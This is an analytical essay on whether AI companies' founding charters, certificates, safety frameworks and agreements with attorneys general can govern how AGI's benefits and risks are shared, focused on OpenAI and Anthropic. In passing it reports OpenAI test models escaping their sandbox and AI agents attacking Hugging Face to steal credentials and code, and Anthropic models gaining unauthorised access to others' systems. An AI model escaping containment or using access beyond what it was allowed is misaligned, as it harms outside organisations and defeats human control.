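# Can an AI company's founding charter govern how the benefits and risks of advanced AI are shared?

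## What a founding charter is and what legal force it has

A founding charter is a company's public statement of its purpose and the principles it says it will follow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Charter in 2018 and stated that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says it exists to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

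Whether anyone can enforce a company's promise to share the gains from AGI depends mostly on where the company has written it down. The same sentence can have no legal force in one document and considerable force in another. If one of these companies built AGI and nearly all of the gains went to its shareholders, a customer could complain and an employee could quit, but neither could get a judge to order the company to comply based on the Charter alone. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, did sue, arguing that it had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, and it did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

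### What there is to share

In 2018, Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, broke the question of benefits into who owns the technology, who gets it, and where the dollars go. He is quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's plan to restructure.

Money is the easiest benefit to count. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protection against AI's risks (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Sharing money is separate from sharing access, since a company could offer its best system cheaply to everyone and still pay all its profits to investors, or give billions away and keep the best system to itself. A company could also share decisions, such as when to release a system and whom to sell it to, but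 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the general public a vote on these. At most, directors, trustees or state officials act in the public's name.

Sharing risks raises questions about who is exposed, who agreed to it and who pays afterwards. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, which describes a company to potential shareholders, and warned in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors who read that can decide not to buy shares, but everyone else faces the same danger, cannot decline it and does not share in the profits.

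In a smaller case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and attacked another company. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) reports that around 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face had no part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI's Charter contains commitments on safety research and on avoiding a race, but none on asking outsiders for consent or compensating them.

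### Who runs a company, and for whom

A board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation. It hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. The kind of corporation determines which purpose or group the director must serve.

Directors of a conventional company may consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so helps shareholders financially, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a commentary on a recent case by the law firm Cooley.

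A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn a great deal of money, but its directors cannot take a share of the earnings, and they owe their duty to the organisation's purpose. Because a nonprofit has no owners to oversee its directors, the law gives that job to a public official. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

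The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding legal document. The statute does not set how much weight each should receive, and under it directors owe outsiders no duty based on those outsiders' interest in the public benefit. It treats a director as having met the duty to shareholders if the balancing decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

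That test is lenient, as a July 2026 ruling illustrates. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue loan that allowed two existing lenders to raise their combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. In a conventional company, the court would have examined whether the directors had followed a process reasonably designed to get the best price. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that this price-centred test does not fit a PBC and dismissed the case. Cooley notes that the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests.

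Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, read the decision as substantial protection for directors of companies with a mission. That reading is right, and a board that turned down money for the sake of safety could reasonably rely on the decision. But the statute would equally protect a board that informed itself about safety and then gave it little weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* accurately describes PBC status as giving "legal latitude". A company can also give up the status fairly easily, because since 2020 Delaware has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes to convert into or out of it.

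OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control and capped what investors could earn. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, which still controls it, took the name OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has been a for-profit company since its founding in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors.

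An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who sits on the board, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. When the 2025 restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Yet through a special class of stock, the Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The 26% measures only the Foundation's claim on profits, so a scholar of nonprofits writing in The Conversation was wrong to conclude from it that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

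Anthropic has taken the split further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, describes one class of stock that elects a majority of the board and another that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust holds the first class and the seven founders hold the second, and neither class has any claim on profits. Buyers of the ordinary shares can profit if the company does well, but together they have 49.9% of the general vote, according to the calculation in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

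### Where a company can write its promise

A company can state its purpose in at least seven kinds of document. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest by how freely the company can change the text on its own and whether outsiders can make it comply.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on a website | The company, at any time | Nobody directly |
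| Founding charter | The company, unless a stronger document ties it down | Nobody directly, unless a contract or settlement refers to it |
| Safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them) | The company | Nobody, unless a law requires the company to follow it; then the state |
| Mission statement in a nonprofit's tax filing | The nonprofit, with each year's form | The tax authority, and only as part of checking that the nonprofit deserves its tax exemption |
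| Certificate of incorporation (the document, filed with a state, that creates a corporation and fixes its purpose and voting rights) | The board, together with the voting shareholders if there are any | For a nonprofit, the attorney general; for a PBC, shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Contract | The parties, if they all agree | The parties |
| Settlement with a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority, in court |

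On its own, a founding charter has no more legal force than any other page on the company's website. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but a company cannot create a fiduciary duty by publishing a statement that it has one. OpenAI's directors did owe a duty to the mission in 2018, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with that mission in its certificate of incorporation.

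But a charter can gain legal force through a stronger document. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit subsidiary, it said all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. An investor who had signed would have struggled to sue OpenAI for choosing safety over returns, but the agreements gave outsiders no right to demand that choice. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California also included the Charter in their agreements with OpenAI. Under Delaware's agreement, OpenAI Group is to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, while California's only requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use.

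A company may promise less when it faces penalties for breaking its promises, as OpenAI did in its safety frameworks. OpenAI has long had a voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published another, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and a California law known as SB 53. If OpenAI breaks this second framework, it faces penalties under the California law. Not for Private Gain found the second framework weaker. Under the voluntary framework, OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate its models, while under the enforceable one it "may solicit and obtain input".

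The tax filing's place in the ranking is debatable, because the form reports a purpose and does not create one. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, filed in late 2025, omits "safely" and the part about financial return. The writer in The Conversation took this as a sign that profit now ranks above safety, which may be right, but the new form matched the wording already in OpenAI's certificate and did not change the directors' legal duties. Months earlier, Not for Private Gain had quoted the certificate's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with no "safely" in that phrase.

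A company's purpose becomes binding once it is in the certificate, because directors' duties attach to it there. The certificate can still be changed. Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that "long term benefit" replaced this wording in later ones. OpenAI Group has less freedom to change its mission, because it needs the Foundation's written approval to amend the article that contains it.

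A contract is harder to escape, since neither side can rewrite it alone. But it protects only the people who signed it, and they can bargain its terms away. For the public's sake, OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies, which left AGI for the nonprofit to govern. In 2025 the two companies agreed on new terms. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any human-level intelligence OpenAI might create, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

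A settlement with a public authority therefore ranks highest, since one party's role is to represent the public. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a San Francisco court resolves disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in OpenAI Group's mission. This notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, and the arrangement relies on an elected official who is willing to use it.

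### Why founders write charters

One reason founders write charters, which bind little by themselves, is to recruit staff. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who later joined Anthropic, called the Charter a "smoke screen" in a 2025 court declaration, saying that OpenAI used it to "attract and retain idealistic talent" and that it put no real check on the company. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports the declaration, along with Markov's remark that a win for Musk could cost Markov a lot of money, because much of Markov's savings were in OpenAI shares. This is one person's account. The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief, partly because it contained factual assertions, so no court has weighed it (*Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*). Even on Markov's reading, the Charter mattered to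 the people it attracted, and staff who joined for a mission can leave over it.

Founders also want donors, lawmakers and the public to trust them. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that its unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. Anthropic uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times in its 318-page prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns there that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose, which is normal because companies have to be careful about what they promise in a prospectus.

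The most serious reason for a charter is to bind whoever controls the company next. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful while few outside laws limited the companies building it. The founders therefore wanted a legal structure that would commit the company itself. Once most of them have left and their special voting share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even if the trust's stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

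All of this is in the certificate and the trust's own documents, rather than in a charter on a website that the next board could simply edit. These documents can also be changed, through their own amendment procedures. In the trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a "failsafe" for shareholders. The required majority was to increase over time as the technology became more powerful.

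## What the charters promise and how they have been rewritten

OpenAI's Charter dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026), and runs to fewer than 500 words. Its commitments follow the mission under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In a sentence before them that is as important as any of the four, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Brockman made the same point in a remark that Not for Private Gain quotes: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

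An outsider can check some of these commitments better than others.

| What OpenAI promises | What an outsider could check | What OpenAI alone judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Prices, customers and contracts, where they are public | Whether these add up to a benefit for all |
| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Who the customers are | How much power is undue |
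| Act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest | Directors' other jobs and known shareholdings | What counts as diligent |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and spread it | Published papers and tools | How much research is needed |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Whether OpenAI is still competing | Whether the conditions hold |
| Be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Test results and products, compared with rivals' | Very little |
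| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Joint projects | How much cooperation is enough |
| Provide public goods, in 2018 including most of its research | The share of its research that it publishes | When safety justifies publishing less |

OpenAI's promise to stay at the cutting edge is the easiest to check, but the company would keep it without any charter because its sales depend on it. The promises that would demand more of OpenAI are vaguer. The Charter doesn't specify a sum of money or a recipient, so nobody could cite it to hold OpenAI to a particular share of AGI's profits.

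Even where the facts are public, the wording usually lets OpenAI deny that it broke a promise. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that two people who recently joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Anyone can verify this on OpenAI's website, but it does not prove that OpenAI failed to "diligently act". Similarly, OpenAI qualified its promise about publishing in the same sentence, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, so evidence that it now publishes little does not show a breach.

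### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's most demanding commitment comes under long-term safety. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

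That number is less definite than it looks. OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this one, and "success" could mean either that the other project builds AGI within two years, whether or not anyone else does, or that it builds AGI first, as the words "before we do" suggest.

The two meanings can give different results when two companies are level. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have an independent 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the condition on the first meaning, since 60% is better than even. It does not meet it on the second, because its chance of being first is only 42%, which is half of the 84% chance that at least one of them succeeds. An equally placed rival can never meet the condition on the second meaning, however likely it is to succeed, because the two companies have the same chance of being first and those chances cannot add up to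 more than 100%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly tied for the lead in late 2026. The clause may already apply under the first meaning, if one thinks AGI is more likely than not within two years. It cannot apply under the second meaning until one company pulls clearly ahead. The second meaning would be odd for a clause against racing, because racing is usually worst when competitors are level.

The Charter does not say who makes the forecast, so by default the job falls to OpenAI's managers and directors, who would be deciding whether to give up their company's main line of work. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, on "safety and security issues". They would have to ignore the cost to investors if standing aside for a rival is a safety issue, but could weigh that cost against the mission if it is business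 strategy. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security issues".

The public has never had anyone independent to judge when the stop-and-assist clause applies, but Microsoft got an independent panel for a similar question. For years its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been reached, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Willison dates the apparent end of this AGI clause to April 27, 2026.

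Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", because former OpenAI staff founded it and it has built its legal structure around a safety mission. But someone reluctant to count it as one could point out that Anthropic has weakened its own safety policy, as described below, and that its models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

"Value-aligned" is even looser, because OpenAI did not say whose values it meant. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI could take Anthropic's refusal as a sign of good values or of values unlike its own.

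Assisting could mean lending researchers, providing computing capacity, sharing the weights of trained models or just passing on safety research. The other project would have to want the help. The two companies would also need legal advice, because antitrust law is meant to prevent leading competitors from agreeing that one of them will stop competing.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. These are allegations, and they concern a different arrangement from the one in the Charter. Still, OpenAI would run less legal risk by stopping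 without an agreement, though it would then be keeping only half of its promise.

The clause sets no deadline, duty to report or penalty, so nothing happens if OpenAI never checks whether its condition has been met. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has checked and concluded that the condition is not met, or has never checked. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stands by the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. The group had already noted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the commitment is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

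By August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation, according to Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*, and some of OpenAI's largest investors had hedged by investing in Anthropic. OpenAI responded with new coding models, volume discounts and a deal to sell its tools through Amazon. This does not breach the Charter, because a company can lead in sales without being close to AGI. But OpenAI's response makes it hard to picture the same managers stopping because a rival had a narrow lead in capability.

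### Six wordings in nine tax filings

OpenAI has rewritten its mission most often in its annual tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the mission wording from every filing for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | OpenAI's description of its mission |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" so that it does the most good for "humanity as a whole"; stay "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans and capabilities openly |
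| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the part about working in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; OpenAI itself will now "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI is now to be one that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

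*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six wordings, which amount to five changes rather than the six in its headline. The article also states that "safely" appeared in every filing before the last, but its list shows that OpenAI added the word only in the form for 2022. From 2016 until then, OpenAI had used the phrase "safe AI technology".

The 2024 wording is the mission as OpenAI had stated it in its 2018 Charter. From 2018 on, OpenAI used a long mission statement in its tax filings and a short one elsewhere, and it dropped the long one in its filing for 2024. Gioino quotes the company's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

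One of the three things that disappeared with the long version was the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had kept it in its forms through 2023, although it had been raising money from investors since 2019. The phrase was defensible as a description of the nonprofit, but it described the whole enterprise poorly. Deleting it made the form more accurate, and OpenAI's need for capital had already weakened the promise long before then.

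The removal of "safely" attracted the most attention. Ebrahim argues in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that if the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical of OpenAI's whole structure, disagrees. Interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he called the removal "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and the Foundation can veto decisions on them.

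Fried is right about the legal position today. The duty to put safety first is in the restructuring agreements and OpenAI Group's certificate, both stronger documents than a tax form. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so at least one regulator reads safety into it. But this protection depends on the agreements, and Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify them. If they agreed, the missing word would matter more.

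The third loss received less comment, though it bears most directly on sharing. For eight tax years, OpenAI wrote that the benefits of AI should be distributed "as widely and evenly" as possible. Its shorter mission keeps the breadth by covering "all of humanity" but drops "evenly". The new wording, unlike the old, would be satisfied if everyone gained a little and a few shareholders gained enormously.

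### Two texts at once

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* under Altman's name (Altman, 2026). It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is the same as in the Charter, but mentions of AGI fall from 12 to two. The words "commit" or "committed" appear five times in the Charter and only once in *Our principles*, in a closing line about making the future better than the past.

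The new principles are more specific than the Charter about prosperity, but they leave much of the work of sharing it to others. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to use its own influence over AGI for the benefit of all. Altman now writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part, and that the world needs huge amounts of AI infrastructure to bring costs down. Building that infrastructure is also OpenAI's business plan. It may well make AI cheap for everyone, which is a real benefit, but the promise covers only access to AI and leaves governments to decide who gets the profits.

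The new list contains no promise to stop and assist. The closest thing is Altman's expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That describes a joint pause after which OpenAI would continue, without having to give way to anyone.

The change probably reflects a different view of the danger as well as commercial interest. The idea behind the 2018 clause is that one careful project should finish first, with everyone else's help. According to Desmarais, Altman wrote on a personal blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes that would not want to help a single rival finish first, however careful it was.

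OpenAI went further in November 2026, when *People must remain in control of the future* described commercial competition as driving progress and said it "helps prevent a concentration of power". The Charter had described late-stage competition as a danger. Both could be true, since competition can spread power and also leave too little time for safety work. But the Charter's remedy for the lack of time was to reduce the number of competitors, and OpenAI now has a stated reason to keep that number up. The company also proposes shared safety standards, which could limit the race without any competitor leaving it.

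The full text of OpenAI's Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, was still on the company's website in August 2026. Under the restructuring agreements, it remains the statement of the principles by which OpenAI Group will carry out its mission. Press coverage in April gave the impression that the new text had replaced it. Desmarais calls the two texts versions of the same document and writes that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", while heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes Altman as rewriting the company's principles.

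OpenAI has two sets of principles, and neither contains a rule for deciding which prevails. The attorneys general can cite the Charter, but in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) names the five newer principles as its guide to building AI and engaging in public policy. An employee who wanted to know whether OpenAI would stand aside for Anthropic could find a written yes in the Charter but no answer in the newer list.

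Altman promised in April that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The same document doesn't mention the Charter and gives no reason for leaving out the Charter's most demanding commitment. By its own standard, OpenAI should have explained the omission.

OpenAI could also edit the Charter with little formality. The California Attorney General must get 21 days' notice of a change to the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter", but "charter" there means the certificate of incorporation. The memorandum contains no such rule for the text of the OpenAI Charter, and that text is not on the list of things OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change. The company has agreed to publish the Charter "as published" at a particular web address. A lawyer for the state would argue that this means the text posted there in October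 2025, while a lawyer for OpenAI might argue that it means whatever is posted there now.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic made its most testable promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. That version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections required for each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Outsiders could not easily verify the capability levels, but they knew what the company was supposed to do when its models reached one.

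On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it presented as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also removed the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed this decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) now has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The public should learn more about the risks under this version, but it has lost a rule about what Anthropic would do in response to them.

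Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still credited the company with honesty, because he thought breaking a commitment officially now was better than breaking it silently later. That seems fair, and Anthropic's record on openness about changes is better than OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps earlier versions on its website and publishes a marked-up comparison for most of them, though it lists none for the major rewrite in February. By July 8, 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision in under five months. Because it changes so often, the policy is closer to a running record of the company's practice than to a constitution.

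Google made a simpler change to its AI principles. The 2018 version, which it wrote after staff protested against a military contract, listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles contain general language about human oversight, international law and human rights, and two Google executives explained the update partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI. Outsiders could have checked the old promise not to build weapons by looking at what Google sold, but they can't check a promise of appropriate oversight that way.

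Elon Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. In Delaware, a majority of shareholders' votes is enough to drop the status. That rule did not apply to xAI, a Nevada company, but it would apply to OpenAI Group and Anthropic. Both states require consent from shareholders, the people most likely to gain when directors no longer have to consider anyone else.

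### Whose consent a change should need

There is a good case for letting companies rewrite these texts. Nobody in 2018 could foresee the industry of 2026, and some of the early promises would do harm if they still applied. If OpenAI were still bound by its 2016 promise to share its plans and capabilities openly, it might have to publish methods that help attackers break into computer systems. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He writes that the worry turned out to be misplaced, and that it led the company to its current practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

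OpenAI changed its approach to GPT-2 because it had learned that a danger was smaller than it had feared. Anthropic and Google instead gave competition as a reason for their changes, but a promise of restraint does little good if it lapses under competitive pressure. The companies have a serious reply that one developer's restraint may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. If so, they should have made the promise conditional on what rivals do from the start, as OpenAI did in a way with its stop-and-assist clause.

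For now, companies can make almost all of these changes without outside agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each rewrite their principles and safety policies on their own. A change to OpenAI Group's mission needs the Foundation's approval, but Not For Private Gain reports that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. California only has the right to be notified.

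A company should be free to tighten a promise, correct a mistake or change its testing methods without an outsider's consent, provided it publishes the old and new texts side by side. The case for requiring consent is much stronger when the company releases itself from an obligation that others have relied on. The attorneys general dropped their objections to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a set of commitments, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain. An office that gave up its objections in return for such a text has a good claim to be asked for consent before the company changes it.

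A modest first step would be to add edits to the Charter to the list of changes that require 21 days' notice. That would prevent an unannounced edit, but it would not have applied in April 2026, when OpenAI left the Charter unchanged and published a different set of principles beside it. Covering that case would require notice for any new document that OpenAI presents as the guide to its mission.

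## What happens when the mission conflicts with money

Anthropic and Google both cited competition when they weakened their promises. Competing in AI costs more than OpenAI or Anthropic can earn from customers or collect in donations, so these two companies depend on outside funders, who can attach conditions to their money or take it elsewhere.

The law lets the board of a public benefit corporation turn down a lucrative offer that conflicts with its mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, points out that Twitter's directors did not have this freedom, because they ran a conventional company, when Elon Musk offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. But an AI company that turns down money still has to fund its next model.

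### How refusing investors becomes more expensive

Financial pressure on the mission builds over several rounds of funding. A more capable model usually needs more computing power, so the company has to raise more money, and investors can ask for better terms in return. Staff take part of their pay in shares, which are worth more if the next round goes well. The company also orders chips and data centres years ahead, assuming it will keep growing. A board that rejects an investor's terms risks losing the new money, reducing the value of its employees' shares and falling behind on its contracts, and it has more to lose in each case than it did a round earlier.

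Investors can also pay in instalments. Those who have yet to pay the next one can press a company to give safety a lower priority, according to Weiss (2026), whom the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) cite in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

OpenAI's history shows how much the terms offered to investors can change. By 2019 its directors had realised that donations would not fund their plans. To accept $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved the operating business and all the employees into a new for-profit subsidiary. The terms still favoured the mission. OpenAI capped investors' returns and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since they might lose all of it. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion on these terms and held 49% of the subsidiary.

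Five years later, in October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on very different terms. Press reports at the time said the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured within two years. Unlike a donor, a lender expects to be repaid whether or not the mission has gone well. The nonprofit's directors could still reject a restructuring, but doing so could now leave OpenAI owing $6.6 billion.

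In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. At the time, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would provide new funding only if OpenAI had a for-profit company with no cap on returns. Weiss quotes critics who warned that the changes would remove most, if not all, of the safeguards OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose.

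The investors got only part of what the plan offered them. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the deal, OpenAI's directors dropped the cap on investors' returns but kept the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general insisted on it, but they did not insist on keeping the cap.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

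Anthropic has relied on investors from the start. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, then $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* puts the money raised at over $107 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately.

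The company has committed to spending far more than that, about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). About $70 billion of this is due within a year. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due under these contracts alone.

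The share sale makes it easier for Anthropic to put safety first in the short run. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the sale brought in roughly $105 billion more. Together these would cover the coming year's $70 billion in committed payments more than three times over. But at that rate, paying the full $895 billion would take almost 13 years, so later annual payments are probably much larger. Anthropic could afford to hold back a dangerous model in 2027, but a few years later it may need the income from each new model to pay for computing power it ordered long before.

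Some of Anthropic's suppliers also rely on outside financing or credit support to buy chips and expand, according to a warning in the company's filing reported by Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. If that support became unavailable or more expensive, the suppliers might deliver computing power late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. An announcement that Anthropic was slowing down could therefore cause these problems before the company missed a payment, because the suppliers' lenders would start to wonder who would use the data centres.

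Several suppliers also own part of the company. Anthropic has committed to paying Google about $121 billion and Amazon $110 billion, and by late 2025 Google had invested roughly $3 billion in Anthropic and Amazon $8 billion. If Anthropic slowed down, both could lose sales and share value, though Google also competes with Anthropic and might pick up its customers.

The new shareholders cannot force faster releases by voting, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would hurt employees, who hold most of their company wealth in shares and options, and the company would raise less from its next sale of shares. It would also hurt the seven founders, whose combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to donate 80%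 of their wealth. Index funds do not exert this pressure, because they buy a company's shares when it belongs to an index. One analytics firm expects them to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

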